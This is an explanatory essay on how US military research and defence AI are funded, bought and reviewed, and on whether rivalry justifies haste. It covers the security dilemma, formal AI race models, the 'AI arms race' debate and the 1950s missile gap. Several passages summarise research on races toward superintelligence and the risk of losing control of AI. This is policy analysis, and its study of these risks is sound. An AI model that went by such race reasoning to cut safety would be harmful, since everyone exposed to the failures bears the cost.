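# Competition with Rivals as a Reason to Fund Military Research and Buy Defence AI Quickly

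## How military research is funded, bought and reviewed

Governments often defend spending on military research by claiming that a rival is ahead in some weapon or technology, or soon will be, and that they must therefore move faster. American politicians made this argument about Soviet missiles in the 1950s, and American and European officials make it today about military artificial intelligence (AI). Governments that argue this way want relative advantage, meaning military strength measured against a rival's.

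Competition with rivals is used to argue for buying weapons faster as well as for spending more. New weapons usually take years to reach the forces that will use them, and part of that time is spent comparing options, testing equipment and asking lawyers whether its use would be legal. Going faster means shortening some of this work. The Pentagon (the US Defense Department, or DoD, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) openly accepted that trade-off in its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025. Acquisition is the whole process by which a defence ministry specifies, buys, tests and delivers equipment or software. Pentagon planners want to field technology "at a rate that outpaces our adversaries", and they want a mandate to accept more risk.

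### Research money and its stages

The Pentagon's budget for research, development, test and evaluation covers far more than science. It came to $152.3 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, which began in October 2023, according to the *Defense Primer* (2024) on this budget, a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Budget officials sort the money under eight codes, by the kind of work it pays for.

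| Code | Official name | What it pays for, in plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of a phenomenon with no product in mind |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Work on a known military problem, before anyone designs a system |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Building components and trying them out |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes for trial in realistic conditions |
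| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering a chosen design for production |
| 6.6 | Management support | Test ranges, laboratories and their staff |
| 6.7 | Operational systems development | Upgrades to existing systems |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | Trial programmes that fund software from a single account |

Only codes 6.1 to 6.3 count as science and technology. They received $21.5 billion in 2024, about 15 per cent of the money that the Congressional Research Service could classify by code. Most of the rest goes on turning existing knowledge into equipment, so a large rise in "military research" may pay for little new science. The science money also supports civilian institutions, with universities receiving nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research funds in 2022. The Pentagon supplies 46 per cent of federal money for university research in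 computer and information sciences.

AI does not fit these codes well. The National Academies define code 6.7 as covering upgrades to systems that are already in the field or approved for full-rate production. But engineers may retrain a target-recognition model every few weeks after it enters service, and it is hard to say whether that is development, an upgrade or maintenance. The Pentagon introduced code 6.8 in its 2021 budget request partly to avoid having to make this distinction.

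### Request, authorisation, appropriation, reconciliation

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, which gives the Pentagon no power to spend. Congress then passes two kinds of law. An authorisation act sets policy, creates or ends programmes and recommends funding levels. An appropriation act supplies the money, for stated purposes and a limited period. Even a programme with a large authorisation has no funds without an appropriation.

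Reconciliation is a procedure that lets the Senate pass a tax and spending bill by simple majority, when most bills in practice need 60 votes out of 100. Defence money approved this way is called "mandatory", to distinguish it from the "discretionary" money in the yearly appropriation acts. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the authorisation for the department at $855.7 billion. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its budget lists $857.6 billion in discretionary money for that year and another $151.5 billion from the 2025 reconciliation law, so about 15 per cent of the total came from outside the annual process. The 2027 request relies more on reconciliation, with $350 billion depending on a bill that Congress had not passed when the Pentagon published the figures in April 2026. Headlines about defence budgets often include such unapproved money in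 the same total as money Congress has already approved.

The timing of the budget matters as much as its size. Military planners usually begin work on a budget about two years before the money arrives. If Congress misses its deadline and passes a stopgap law, that law normally forbids new programmes. An official who wants a new weapon this year therefore has to find money that Congress has granted for something else, or money with few conditions on it.

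### Routes and contracts

A programme also needs a route (the rules and reviews under which officials manage it) and a contract with whoever does the work. People often confuse the two. An "other transaction" is a kind of contract, and a programme on any route, including the middle-tier and software routes, may use one.

The traditional route, major capability acquisition, is for warships, aircraft and other large systems. Officers first write what the weapon must do, and for two decades a joint process across the armed services had to approve that requirement. Analysts then compare the proposed weapon with other ways of meeting the need. At three later decision points, senior officials allow the programme, in turn, to mature its technology, engineer a design and begin production. Production starts with a small batch ("low-rate initial production") that supplies units for testing. Under the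 U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* section, programmes that will cost more than $1 billion to develop or $4.5 billion to buy, in 2024 dollars, receive the heaviest oversight.

The traditional route is slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, put the average wait for a first usable capability at over 12 years in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Less than two years earlier, in *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024), it had reported a rise from 8 years to 11. The November 2025 strategy removes some of the route's early steps by abolishing the joint requirements process and replacing the comparison of alternatives with experiments and demonstrations.

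Congress created the middle-tier route in 2015 for programmes that should take two to five years. Its rapid prototyping branch aims to put a working prototype in the field within five years of an approved requirement. Its rapid fielding branch is for proven technology, and production should begin within six months and fielding should finish within five years. Title 10 of the U.S. Code frees both branches from the joint requirements process and from Directive 5000.01, the Pentagon's basic policy on acquisition, and allows at most six months to approve a requirement. A programme manager may also ask for a quick waiver of regulations that cause delay and add little or no value.

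The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with immature technology, and some ended without delivering anything that forces could use. Less paperwork had not made the engineering go faster. GAO recommended that programmes start with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

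Software has its own route, which Congress designed for frequent releases. Programmes should show that their software is fit for operational use within a year of first committing money, and then deliver improvements at least once a year. They are also exempt from the joint requirements process and, unless officials decide otherwise, from Directive 5000.01. Under the U.S. Code, the route can include hardware only if it is commercial or ready-made and the software is embedded in it. In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this the preferred route for all software development. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, question whether it can keep pace with AI systems, whose data and models keep changing. A separate route for urgent needs in the field has a two-year limit.

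Other transactions are legally binding agreements that are exempt from most procurement law. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists the rules that do not apply, including those on advertising the work, holding a competition and justifying the price. The Pentagon uses these agreements to attract companies that would otherwise refuse to deal with it. A prototype agreement normally needs a significant contribution from such a company or from a non-profit research institute, though DAU's *Contracting Cone*, a guide from the Pentagon's training university for buyers, gives other ways to qualify, such as a supplier paying a third of the cost. Use grew from 496 contract actions in 2017 to 4,391 in 2022. Losing bidders have fewer ways to protest. Since a rule change by DoD (2023), the maker of a prototype can receive the production contract without a new competition, even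 if the original invitation did not mention production.

A commercial solutions opening is a way to choose a supplier. Officials describe a problem instead of issuing a detailed specification, companies propose solutions, and the result is often an "other transaction" agreement. Hegseth's March 2025 order made both the default for programmes on the software route.

### Four checks

None of these routes or contracts determines whether a weapon works or is lawful to use. Four separate checks are relevant to those questions, and public debate tends to confuse them with one another.

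In operational testing, typical users try equipment in realistic conditions, independently of the people who built or bought it. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plan in writing and afterwards reports whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive a report identical to the defence secretary's. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, simulation alone does not count as operational testing, the contractor's staff may not help to conduct the test, and the programme may not go beyond low-rate production until the testing is complete and the Director has submitted the report. The Director has no veto, however, because an unfavourable report also meets the requirement. Commanders can start using the weapon before these steps are complete, in which case the Director must report as soon as practicable.

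The legal definition of a major programme excludes the middle-tier and software routes, so the bar on full production does not apply to programmes that use them. Pentagon policy still requires those programmes to be tested, but late testing does not automatically delay production.

A legal weapons review assesses whether forces could use a new weapon in accordance with the law of war. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and carries out similar reviews under its own policy, which dates from 1974. Lawyers in the armed services review a weapon before it is fielded, ideally early in development. They check whether a treaty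 bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. A finding that the weapon is unlawful should stop it. But the lawyers work for the ministry that wants the weapon, states rarely publish their findings, and approval covers the weapon's intended use, not every later attack. The Pentagon's law-of-war directive requires the review, as Directive 5000.01 does, so a middle-tier programme must undergo one even if it is exempt from Directive 5000.01.

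Policy approval applies to a narrower class of weapons, namely autonomous systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These officials consider whether the department wants and trusts a weapon, so they can stop its development or fielding even if the lawyers have cleared it. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

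Ethical principles are the weakest of these checks. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governable means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Programme staff are meant to apply the principles from a system's design to its retirement, through procedures the Pentagon calls Responsible AI. No official has a general power to halt a programme for breaching the principles. They have force when another decision-maker, such as the officials who apply Directive 3000.09, makes following them a condition of approval.

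### An invented drone, from laboratory to unit

Suppose the US Army wants a small attack drone with software that recognises armoured vehicles. Years earlier, a university group worked on image recognition with 6.1 funds, and an army laboratory used 6.2 funds to adapt the method to vehicles seen from above. A company has since flown a prototype with 6.4 funds. Then intelligence officials report that a rival is about to field something similar, and the defence secretary promises several thousand drones within two years.

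A normal budget cycle would use up the whole two years before the deadline, so officials turn to reconciliation funds. The airframe is a new military design, which rules out the software route for the drone as a whole, so they put the aircraft on the middle tier and manage the software separately. A commercial solutions opening leads to a prototype agreement, and the same company expects the production contract. Nobody has spent a year studying whether artillery or an existing missile could do the job. Skipping that study may be sensible if the need is plain, but otherwise the military may spend a lot on a drone it didn't need.

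The pressure to buy quickly does most harm in testing. The company trained its software largely on summer images of tanks in open country. The testers want to try it in snow and woodland, with decoys, radio jamming, and tractors and ambulances that the drone should leave alone. That would take months, but the programme manager offers a week on a desert range. The lawyer and the officials who apply Directive 3000.09 need to know how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank. If the testers get only that week, the lawyer and officials must rely on the company's own figures, and both reviews take place on schedule but with less evidence.

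The designers can avoid the Directive 3000.09 review by having an operator confirm every target, because the drone is then not an autonomous weapon system. That choice is attractive when a deadline is close, and arguably safer. The Responsible AI paperwork, such as a record of where the training images came from, is likely to be put off because the project can go ahead without it.

The first few hundred drones reach a unit on time. Within weeks, jamming cuts the link to the operators, and the soldiers ask for an update that lets the drones attack without confirmation. That update would turn them into autonomous weapon systems and require the senior approval that the designers had avoided. Meanwhile, the company is retraining the software on images from the field, as its contract encourages. By autumn the drones are running software that neither the testers nor the lawyer saw in spring, and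 someone has to decide which checks to repeat.

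## The argument from relative advantage and the conditions under which it holds

The officials in the drone example hurried because a rival was about to field something similar. Planners reasoned this way long before AI. A British army memorandum of 1903 discussed whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border, where Russia might build one too. Britain would gain a considerable advantage if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money, but it would be no weaker than before. The author therefore favoured building. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that the memorandum left out a fourth possibility, in which neither country built.

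At its strongest, the modern argument is that a weapon's worth depends on what the other side has, so a country that stands still can become weaker. On this view, new weapons take so long to arrive that a government that waits for proof of a rival's lead will get that proof too late to respond. If the country holds back, the rival will build the technology anyway, perhaps with less care. Haste causes failures, but delay also harms soldiers when they have to fight with older equipment.

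*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states the argument as a formula, U = m(own) − ψ × m(rival). A country's security (U) is its own AI capability minus the rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient" (ψ). Whenever ψ is above zero, a country that pauses alone to make its systems safer loses security as the rival advances. Both countries therefore cut safety work to the minimum, although both would be better off with more. This conclusion largely follows from the formula's design, which has no term for accidents.

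The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created in 2018, gave the case for urgency official backing. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned in its 2021 final report that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and urged the Pentagon to be ready for AI by 2025. American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy, similarly predicts that countries that fall behind in AI will depend on foreign technology and be vulnerable to coercion.

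### The five premises

The argument succeeds only if five things are true.

1. The rival is pursuing the technology and is close or ahead. A published plan or a few prototypes may not amount to either.
2. Falling behind would seriously harm security. It might not, if the rival cannot turn its lead into victory or coercion, or if there would be time to catch up.
3. The extra money or speed will change the relative position. Money achieves little if the real obstacle is immature engineering or a shortage of trained people.
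4. The rival's response will not cancel the gain. If the rival speeds up by the same amount, both sides pay more for the balance they already had.
5. The added risk of failure or misuse is smaller than the gain. Failure includes weapons that don't work, and misuse includes attacks on the wrong people.

A government's claim that a rival is ahead, or soon will be, supports only premise 1. Even if the claim is true, the other four premises could still be false.

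A government doesn't have to be certain of the premises, because it may sensibly insure against an unlikely disaster. The United States built the atomic bomb partly on this reasoning, since it did not know how far Germany had got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. But a government that is 80 per cent sure of each of the five premises, on independent grounds, should be only about 33 per cent sure of all five. The possible loss must then be very large to justify the cost.

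Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension. Hurrying is unnecessary if the rival is far behind and may not help if it is far ahead. Speed looks most useful when the two sides are nearly level, which is also when the danger is greatest in some of the models described below.

### The security dilemma

Premise 4 is about the rival's response, which Jervis examined as the security dilemma. When a state takes steps to make itself safer, it makes others less safe, and they respond. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. But the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

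Jervis compared the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, all the hunters eat well if they stay at their posts, but a hunter who expects someone else to run off after a rabbit does better to chase one too. Trust can secure cooperation here because everyone prefers it to any other outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Trust cannot secure cooperation in that case, though repeating the game can.

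Both games depend heavily on how badly a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. A state that could survive the rival's head start can wait and see. American officials and scientists were divided over this point, which is premise 2, when they debated a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, while supporters said that in that case "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

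The strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jervis combined these two factors into four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Arms races are likely, and each side is tempted to strike first | The dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly secure |
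| Observers can tell them apart | There is no dilemma, but aggression is possible and defenders get some warning | Very stable |

*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) argues that an intermediate advantage for attackers is worst, because states must arm heavily to deter attack and the wars that do happen are longer and more destructive. It therefore disputes the usual view that a greater advantage for attackers always makes things worse.

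Jervis distinguished defensive weapons from offensive ones mainly by movement. A fort can keep an army out but cannot be used to invade. Short-range fighters and anti-aircraft missiles are harder to classify, because they protect territory but can also cover an advance, as Egypt's air defences did when it attacked Israel in 1973. He accepted that no sharp line exists, but thought many weapons are clearly defensive or clearly offensive.

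This test works poorly for software, which has no range or weight of its own. Horowitz (2018) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that rapid image recognition is used both to sort holiday photographs and to analyse video from military drones. A program that warns a garrison of approaching tanks could also guide a drone to tanks across the border. Satellites can count forts and missile silos, but a software update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks. Military AI therefore belongs mostly in the top row of the table. The machines that carry it still give some information, since a fixed gun that shoots down incoming rockets remains defensive however advanced its software is.

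Software may also lead both sides to compete on speed. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) cites Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, who asked what the United States should do if its competitors let machines make decisions and those machines turn out to be faster, even if their decisions are bad. If the United States automates too, its rivals have a reason to automate further. Both sides could end up with the same military balance as before and less human control over how a war escalates.

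Arming is still sometimes the right choice, even though the rival will arm in response. Scharre reports a reply by the political scientist Charles Glaser, who observed that making a rival less secure can be useful, for example by deterring an attack. Pointing out that a dilemma exists is therefore not enough to assess Premise 4, which also requires an estimate of how the rival will respond and how much harm that will do.

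### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off behind premise 5. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill, called its capability, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety effort, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

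A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose team A's capability is 0.2 higher than team B's, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.8, so each team values the other's success at 0.2. If both took full precautions, A would win safely, and the payoffs would be 1 for A and 0.2 for B.

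B can raise its expected payoff from 0.2 to almost 0.8 by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, which puts it ahead of A. A then lowers its own safety to get back in front, B cuts again, and so on. To win, B must always go 0.2 lower than A. The cutting stops when winning this way is worth no more to B than letting A win. If s is A's safety, this happens when s − 0.2 = 0.2 × s, so s = 0.25. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

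A still wins, but there is now a 75 per cent chance of disaster. A's expected payoff has fallen from 1 to 0.25 and B's from 0.2 to 0.05. The race has changed nothing about who comes first. The formula gives these risks for other cases:

| A's lead | Risk of disaster if enmity is 0.8 | Risk of disaster if enmity is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

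The leader can be careful if it has a large lead or if it could accept a rival's success. Greater variation in skill between teams also lowers the risk, because taking fewer precautions then makes up for less of the difference between them.

More information about the teams' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster. Suppose that enmity is still 0.8 but the two capabilities can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The average risk is zero if neither team knows either capability, 27 per cent if each knows only its own, and 35 per cent if both know both. A team has a reason to gamble if it learns that it is weak or that its rival is close. But if the maximum capability is 1 instead of 2, the risk falls from 63 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 59 per cent when both know both.

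Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out a good deal. The team with the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part, and teams cannot watch each other and stop. They assumed premise 2 by making the prize big enough to transform the winner's position, and they fixed each team's capability, so extra money cannot improve it. The model also fits some weapons much better than others. A drone that mistakes an ambulance for a tank kills the people inside, but it does not ruin both countries. And when two armies buy drones year after year, there is usually no single winner.

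### Luck and the option of stopping

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model. In their version, a better-prepared state is more likely to win but can still lose, and "decisiveness" measures how much a small lead improves its chances. When decisiveness is low, taking risks gains little, so states stay careful. As it rises, they usually take more risk. They find that openness about capabilities is safer than secrecy unless decisiveness is high, because states that learn their capabilities are far apart have less reason to compete.

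The paper's example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was soon spending heavily and worrying less about safety. This history fits the model, but the country had also entered the war by then, which could explain the change by itself.

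*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, resembles Jervis's stag hunt. Each side would rather cooperate if the other does too, because an uncontrolled system would threaten both, so racing may not be the only rational choice.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when the argument from relative advantage would hold. Two states each choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, they allow a catastrophe to be worse than total defeat. If the states are nearly level and think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with the value of the prize, both race. If they think it would be bad enough, both pause. Between these two cases, either outcome is stable, and trust determines which one they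 get. When the states are unevenly matched, the leader may pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. The result therefore depends on what each state's leaders believe about the danger. The 15 per cent figure comes from surveys about superintelligence, so it is not a suitable estimate for ordinary military software.

The outcome of a race also depends on whether rivals can see each other stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms develop a technology that grows more dangerous as it advances. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. If each takes long enough to find out, both may continue until disaster. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, every equilibrium (a set of choices that neither firm would change alone)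 ends in disaster. Better monitoring can backfire when trust is moderate, because each firm may wait for the other to stop first.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can pause and restart development while safety research catches up at a steady rate. Both firms race when the risk of catastrophe is low, and they may race or hold back when it is moderate. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that maximise profit, but they think their results may apply to the United States and China. If so, most military AI probably belongs in the low-risk region, because its failures rarely threaten both sides at once. Governments would then keep racing, and individual failures would harm the people caught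 up in them.

All these authors assume rational players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave. Paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe move, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money. Unsafe moves raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

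The researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. After their planned tests failed, the researchers looked for other patterns among 338 participants. People were clearly more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind, although that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. These exploratory findings need repeating, but they suggest that fear of a rival can drive risk-taking even among people who are not fond of risk.

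### The dispute over the phrase "AI arms race"

Scharre does not think there is an AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which reserves the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of the competition between them. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, or about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He adds that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

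The spending figure is limited evidence because Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small share of a budget can be growing very quickly. The figure is also old, and Chatham House (2026) finds that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses is accelerating worldwide. Scharre has since told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget, and that the real contest is over which organisation can adopt it successfully.

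He is more worried about how the phrase affects people who believe it. In Foreign Affairs (2019) he argued that the real danger for each country was a rush to deploy unsafe AI, caused by the perception of a race, rather than falling behind. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, had warned that both race rhetoric and an actual race could encourage corner-cutting on safety and governance and make conflict more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) goes further and suggests that officials might accept a risk of more than 10 per cent of losing control of AI to avoid lagging behind a rival.

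Scharre's main example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to stay on schedule, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The case clearly shows that skipping tests can be deadly, but it is poor evidence about rivalry because the programme manager blamed a domestic funding deadline.

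According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies promote the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. Their interest in light regulation and large contracts is a reason to check their claims, but China may still be advancing quickly. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the competition is not a race and is not worth running. *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang, 2019) accepts part of the Commission's account of China but recommends a mix of competition and cooperation.

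The Commission's supporters can grant much of this. They need only show that a rival is arming itself with AI and that responding slowly would be harmful. The first point depends on evidence about Chinese forces, not on how "arms race" is defined. The critics have a stronger objection to premise 5, because someone who has already decided that losing is unthinkable will accept almost any shortcut.

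### Adopting a technology and having it first

Horowitz doubts the assumption, often made by supporters of urgency, that whoever gets a technology first keeps the advantage. His main example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but, as the world's leading user of battleships, at first saw it as a base for planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield and transformed war at sea.

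His "adoption capacity" theory explains such cases by how much money and organisational change a technology requires. The money depends on the price of each unit and whether a commercial market for the technology lowers it. The organisational change can be difficult because a new way of fighting may upset what a force sees as its main task or threaten the standing of its senior people, such as fighter pilots in an air force. A technology that is cheap and easy to absorb spreads quickly, so the first user's lead is short. If a technology requires difficult organisational change, the advantage goes to whoever can make that change, which a leading military may find especially hard because it sees little reason to change.

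Much military AI builds on commercial research, which rivals can copy or buy. Horowitz therefore expects military AI to spread quickly and to give first movers only a limited advantage in most uses. But he says early adopters could gain a lasting lead if the most valuable military uses come from secret defence research, or if computing power becomes too expensive for all but the richest states.

This changes what counts as useful speed in premise 3. Buying a system a year early gains little if units have nobody who can maintain it and commanders go on fighting as before. Horowitz still sees a reason for the United States to hurry. He warns that it could take its superiority for granted and be overtaken, as the Royal Navy was when other countries worked out how to use its invention, the aircraft carrier.

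## Sputnik, the missile gap and the 1983 Strategic Computing Initiative

The Soviet Union gave Americans a sharp warning against complacency in 1957. On 26 August it announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States had done neither, and no country could stop an ICBM in flight.

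President Eisenhower's administration responded to Sputnik in 1958 by setting up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) within the Pentagon. The agency, which became DARPA when "Defense" was added to its name, pays universities and companies for research that may well fail but could bring large benefits. Its stated mission is still "to create and prevent technological surprise". In *Department of Defense (DOD) Fiscal Year 2016 Science and Technology Programs*, Prabhakar (2015), then DARPA's director, traced this mission to a commitment after Sputnik that the United States would be "the initiator and not the victim" of such surprises. Preventing surprise is defensive, but an agency that also sets out to surprise rivals gives them a reason to found one of their own, as the security dilemma predicts.

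### A forecast of 500 missiles

*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird, describes the "missile gap" as a comparison between the ICBMs the United States planned to have and those intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would have. In late 1957 the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 24 Atlas missiles ready by 1960 and 65 by 1961.

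The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake about bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American observers counted 28 of the new Bison bombers, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. They estimated future production from the factory's floor space, assuming that it ran two shifts and would grow more efficient, and that the Soviets would build a second plant. This gave about 500 bombers by the early 1960s. The number seemed plausible because American studies also suggested that the Soviet Union would need roughly 500 to destroy the targets that analysts believed it wanted to hit.

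CIA economists found the error by studying the bombers' tail numbers. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten. The agencies dropped the large bomber forecast at about the time of Sputnik. According to Kaplan, Air Force analysts then kept the figure of 500 but applied it to ICBMs instead of bombers.

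The agencies revised their missile forecasts several times over the next four years. The table compares two of those forecasts with the number of launchers the CIA later concluded had existed.

| Date | Main forecast of February 1960 | Air Force forecast of February 1960 | Main forecast of June 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | 4 |
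| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 91 |

The main forecast of February 1960 was at least 35 times too high for the following year. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of the current force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Their forecast of 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, given in the *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department, proved right.

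### Why the analysts were wrong

The Soviet Union was hard to observe. Foreigners could not visit most of it, the CIA had no well-placed spy in the missile programme for most of the 1950s, and the U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of the country. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took advantage of this in February 1959 by announcing that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June.

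The analysts also expected the Soviets to deploy their first ICBM, the SS-6, widely because they kept testing it. This was reasonable but wrong. The SS-6 was enormous, needed a lot of support equipment and used very cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviets put it at only one operational site and concentrated on the SS-7, a smaller missile whose fuel they could store.

There were signs of the mistake well before 1961. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas, knew from his company's experience that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. The low count could have meant that the forecast was too high, but Lanphier decided that the CIA's staff were undercounting the tests, and took this claim to Senator Stuart Symington and the CIA's director. An official committee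 found no extra tests, and suggested that Lanphier's sources had also counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

When a panel of missile experts met in August 1959, it expected to hear of 20 to 30 further Soviet missile tests since the previous November, but there had been 15. US intelligence agencies then accepted that the Soviets were not running a crash programme, but still predicted that they would build hundreds of missiles. CIA analysts also calculated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and nobody had seen signs of work on that scale.

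Air Force analysts correctly replied that the agencies had not looked everywhere. Some officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, said the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Disproving such claims required photographing every place where a missile might be.

The first successful flight of a CORONA spy satellite with a camera, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country. In spring 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his American and British handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. By September, satellite pictures had shown that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites or were barely under construction. Bird and Bird conclude that the United States had been ahead in 1961, and probably since 1959.

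### Who gained, and what the money bought

The errors closely matched the services' interests. In August 1960 the Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, predicted 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. The CIA predicted 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, predicted 200. The Army and Navy's figure was the most accurate, but others in government dismissed it partly because the two services had an interest in a low estimate.

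Convair stood to win a larger missile contract if the Soviet programme was large. Symington wanted to be president, and he and other Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the missile gap to attack Eisenhower's defence policy. Eisenhower was sceptical. He had asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap, and learned how much that forecast had relied on guesses. But he couldn't explain his confidence in public without revealing the U-2 flights.

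The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a 1968 talking paper, maintains that the forecasts contributed to the alarm, but so did the impression made by Soviet missile and space successes from summer 1957. The agency had an interest in saying so, though Sputnik would clearly have frightened people without any secret estimate.

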